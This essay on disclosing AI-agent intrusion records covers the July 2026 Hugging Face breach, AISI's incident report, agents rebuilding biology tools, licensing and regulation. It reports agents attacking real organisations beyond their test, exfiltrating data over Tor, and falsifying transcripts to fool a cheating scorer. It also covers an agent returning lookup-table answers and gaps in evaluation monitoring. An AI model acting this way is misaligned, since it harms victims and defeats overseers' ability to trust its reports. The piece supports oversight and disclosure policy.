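Hugging Face published more about the individual steps, and earlier. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, rebuild the timeline and extract indicators of compromise. The company followed with a technical timeline on 27 July. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, a post by the link blogger skybrian, quotes the timeline's figures of about 17,600 recovered actions in about 6,280 clusters.

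The security company Elastic used the timeline to list detection rules that its customers could switch on for each stage. This is a vendor's account of its own product, and matching a rule to a stage after the event doesn't prove that the rule would have raised an alert in time. Elastic didn't need the full logs, because a description of each stage was enough to choose the rules. A per-action record could also show whether the rules responded.

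### An evaluator reporting on its own test

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers a test for which AISI was the evaluator, owned the logs and wrote the report. AISI ran seven models on two cyber ranges in 122 runs, with internet access on and the developers' cyber classifiers off. On 28 July its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the alert and then searched them with automated scans and manual review. In 10 runs, agents had acted against real people and organisations.

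AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol in a single run. It published a summary for the public and a longer technical report. Before publishing, it told GitHub, the code-sharing website where much of this had taken place, and worked with it to remove what the agents had left behind and notify affected users. This order made sense because one agent had left public instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents had found and used them. If AISI had published first, other people could have found the instructions too.

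The GPT-5.6 Sol actions came from one run, so the other nine runs were of Mythos 5. That is 21% of AISI's 43 Mythos 5 runs, compared with 3% of its 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs. But a reader with only the table of counts would not know that most of the actions came from one sustained line of activity by one agent, as AISI explains, or that later agents reused its material. The nine runs are therefore not independent, and 21% would be a poor prediction for a new test.

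AISI admits that it had no monitoring of the evaluation itself, so general security monitoring caught the activity only after the fact. The actions took place between 25 and 28 July, so some may have gone unnoticed for days. An organisation that wanted only to protect its reputation would probably have left this out, but readers still have to accept AISI's word that the other 112 runs contained nothing similar. AISI said it intended to have METR carry out an independent review, with the scope still under discussion. That review could usefully include a check of randomly chosen runs, like METR's check of randomly chosen messages.

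AISI also continued to publish in stages. On 1 October it described changes to the security of its evaluations, and on 23 October it examined why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. Publishing the basic facts first let others check their own tests without waiting three months for the explanation.

### What AI agents can rebuild from a description

Muthupandiyan and colleagues tested how well AI agents can fill in what a biology publication leaves out. They told four agents to build a working version of a design tool from either the abstract of a paper about it or the whole paper. The agents had the tool's training data, or a similar set, and 12 hours on one graphics processor, but no internet access. Each agent made three attempts with the abstract and three with the whole paper.

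The researchers divided the rebuilt tool's score by the original's, so 100% means the two did equally well on one chosen measure. The table gives the average across the four agents.

| Tool | With the abstract | With the full paper | Mean cost of an attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed closed tool that designs molecules | 100.9% | 99.8% | $12.73 |
| ProteinMPNN, which designs protein sequences | 84.5% | 92.2% | $19.22 |
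| RFdiffusion3, which designs protein structures | No clear success | No clear success | $31.24 |

The molecule tool's makers had kept its code private, and the agents matched its score from a one-paragraph description. For ProteinMPNN, giving the agents the full paper helped a little. Agents given only the abstract came close to the 89% that the original code reached when the researchers trained it for the same 12 hours.

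The results should be discounted somewhat. The molecule tool was scored on whether its designs were chemically valid, which is fairly easy to achieve and doesn't measure whether they would be useful. The agents may also have remembered parts of the published papers from their training. An AI judge found clear signs of this in seven of the 72 attempts and possible signs in another 17, mostly for ProteinMPNN. On RFdiffusion3, the most complex tool, GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 100%, but only by returning known structures from a lookup table instead of building the tool.

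Like an abstract, a redacted row names the method, the kind of target and the result but omits the details needed to carry out the attack. For a common technique, such as searching files for passwords, removing the command offers little protection because an agent could probably write it for a few dollars or less. For a long attack through an undiscovered flaw, the failure on the most complex tool suggests that redaction still offers some protection, though Muthupandiyan and colleagues expect agents to improve.

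The agents in the experiment could score their own attempts as they worked, but an attacker who wants to know whether a rebuilt command will go undetected needs a copy of the target network with the same security product.

The agents received the training data in every attempt, so the study does not show what they could have done without it. Muthupandiyan and colleagues suggest controlling access to data as one way to limit misuse. In a detection record, the closest equivalent to that data is the list of what each product missed. In October, AISI reported that leaving certain data out of the training of open protein models was an effective safeguard, but that further training might undo it. Withholding detection results would likewise not stop attackers who can test the product themselves.

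In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black expect coding agents to help people get around safeguards by modifying or building the tools themselves. Researchers working on intrusion studies should therefore ask, before redacting a field, whether an agent could restore it from the remaining fields. They could test this by giving an agent the redacted rows and a copy of the range, then counting how many commands it recovers.

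### Obstacles besides the hazard

#### Licences and consent

Some software licences forbid customers to publish test results without the vendor's permission. Lawyers often call such a term a DeWitt clause, after a computer scientist whose comparison of databases displeased Oracle in the early 1980s. Security companies have used these clauses too. In 2003 a New York court ordered Network Associates, which made McAfee antivirus software, to stop using one. The court objected to the clause's misleading wording and did not rule that all such clauses were invalid.

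Researchers should therefore read the licence before they install a product on their range. Calling the product "product A" may not help if the licence restricts any publication of results. Open-source software such as Wazuh avoids the problem, but results for it don't show how the commercial products many companies rely on would have done.

Researchers can instead ask vendors for consent, as MITRE does. Vendors that expect a poor result can then decline to take part, and the steep fall in MITRE's participants since 2023 shows how much data a voluntary programme can lose. Researchers should at least agree the terms of publication with the vendor before the test, including how long it has to fix a gap, because a vendor that can refuse publication after seeing its results will be tempted to allow only the good ones.

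AI developers also have secrets to protect. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI removed details from METR's report, including part of one agent's name and the method for estimating how long the agents' containers took to reset. As a result, readers can't repeat METR's estimate of how much activity the resets erased. This matters little here but would matter more in a detection record.

#### Keeping the range usable

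AISI will want to test later models on Zero Energy. Counts per technique reveal little about a range's layout, but redacted rows in order roughly show a successful route through it. Researchers could publish the counts while they are still using a range and the rows when they retire it.

The Hugging Face intrusion shows that agents under test also look for information about the scoring. According to METR, the agents seem to have attacked the company mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it, and less to steal answers. They had concluded from a published paper about the test that the scorer would check their transcripts for cheating, so they learned to falsify the transcripts, although OpenAI had not switched on such a check. Publishing a detailed account of how a study detects cheating may therefore teach the next agent what to hide. This is a reason to show the exact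 method to reviewers and give the public a general description with the number of runs excluded.

#### Cost

METR estimates that it used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models to analyse the intrusion, or about $300 for each of 1,300 transcripts. At that rate, analysing the 23 successful runs on Zero Energy would cost about $7,000, roughly the same as the runs themselves. The $7,000 figure is crude, because METR repeated some of its analysis and its transcripts were often millions of words long, but it suggests that computing costs need not stop an institute from making a detection record.

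People's time is likely to be the larger expense. METR's AI analysts wrote well over a thousand pages, but METR found the analysts unreliable. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A small research team could check only a fraction of such output, so it may do better to publish accurate rows for a few runs than doubtful ones for all of them. It should choose those runs at random, or readers will suspect that it picked the convenient ones.

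### What the rules ask for

No rule or standard seems to require a record that pairs an AI agent's actions with what the defences logged. The nearest legal duty is in Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, which obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. But The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the duty begins only when a developer puts a model on the market, and OpenAI says the main model behind the intrusion was an internal one it never released. A planned test that goes well, such as Zero Energy, would not count as an incident.

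Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants a law requiring companies to publish agent traces, which show what their engineers asked for and what the agents did. Victims would find the traces useful and have a strong claim to them. But requiring publication as a general rule would go too far, because a trace can contain working commands and undisclosed flaws. Requiring companies to give traces to the victim and a vetted reviewer would meet most of the need.

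STREAM, a standard for reporting evaluations that researchers proposed in 2025, covers tests of chemical and biological abilities but not a network's defences. The US standards body NIST has issued voluntary guidance on evaluating AI models and managing their misuse, but it does not appear to call for step-by-step detection results.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, comes closer. Developers who follow it include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation in their reports to the AI Office. The samples can be records of whole runs, but they go only to the AI Office, not the public, and the code doesn't call for developers to include the defences' logs.

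Five samples are also too few to find rare behaviour. In AISI's incident, agents broke the rules in 10 of 122 runs. If AISI had sent a regulator five of those runs, chosen at random, there would have been a 65% chance that agents broke the rules in none of the five.
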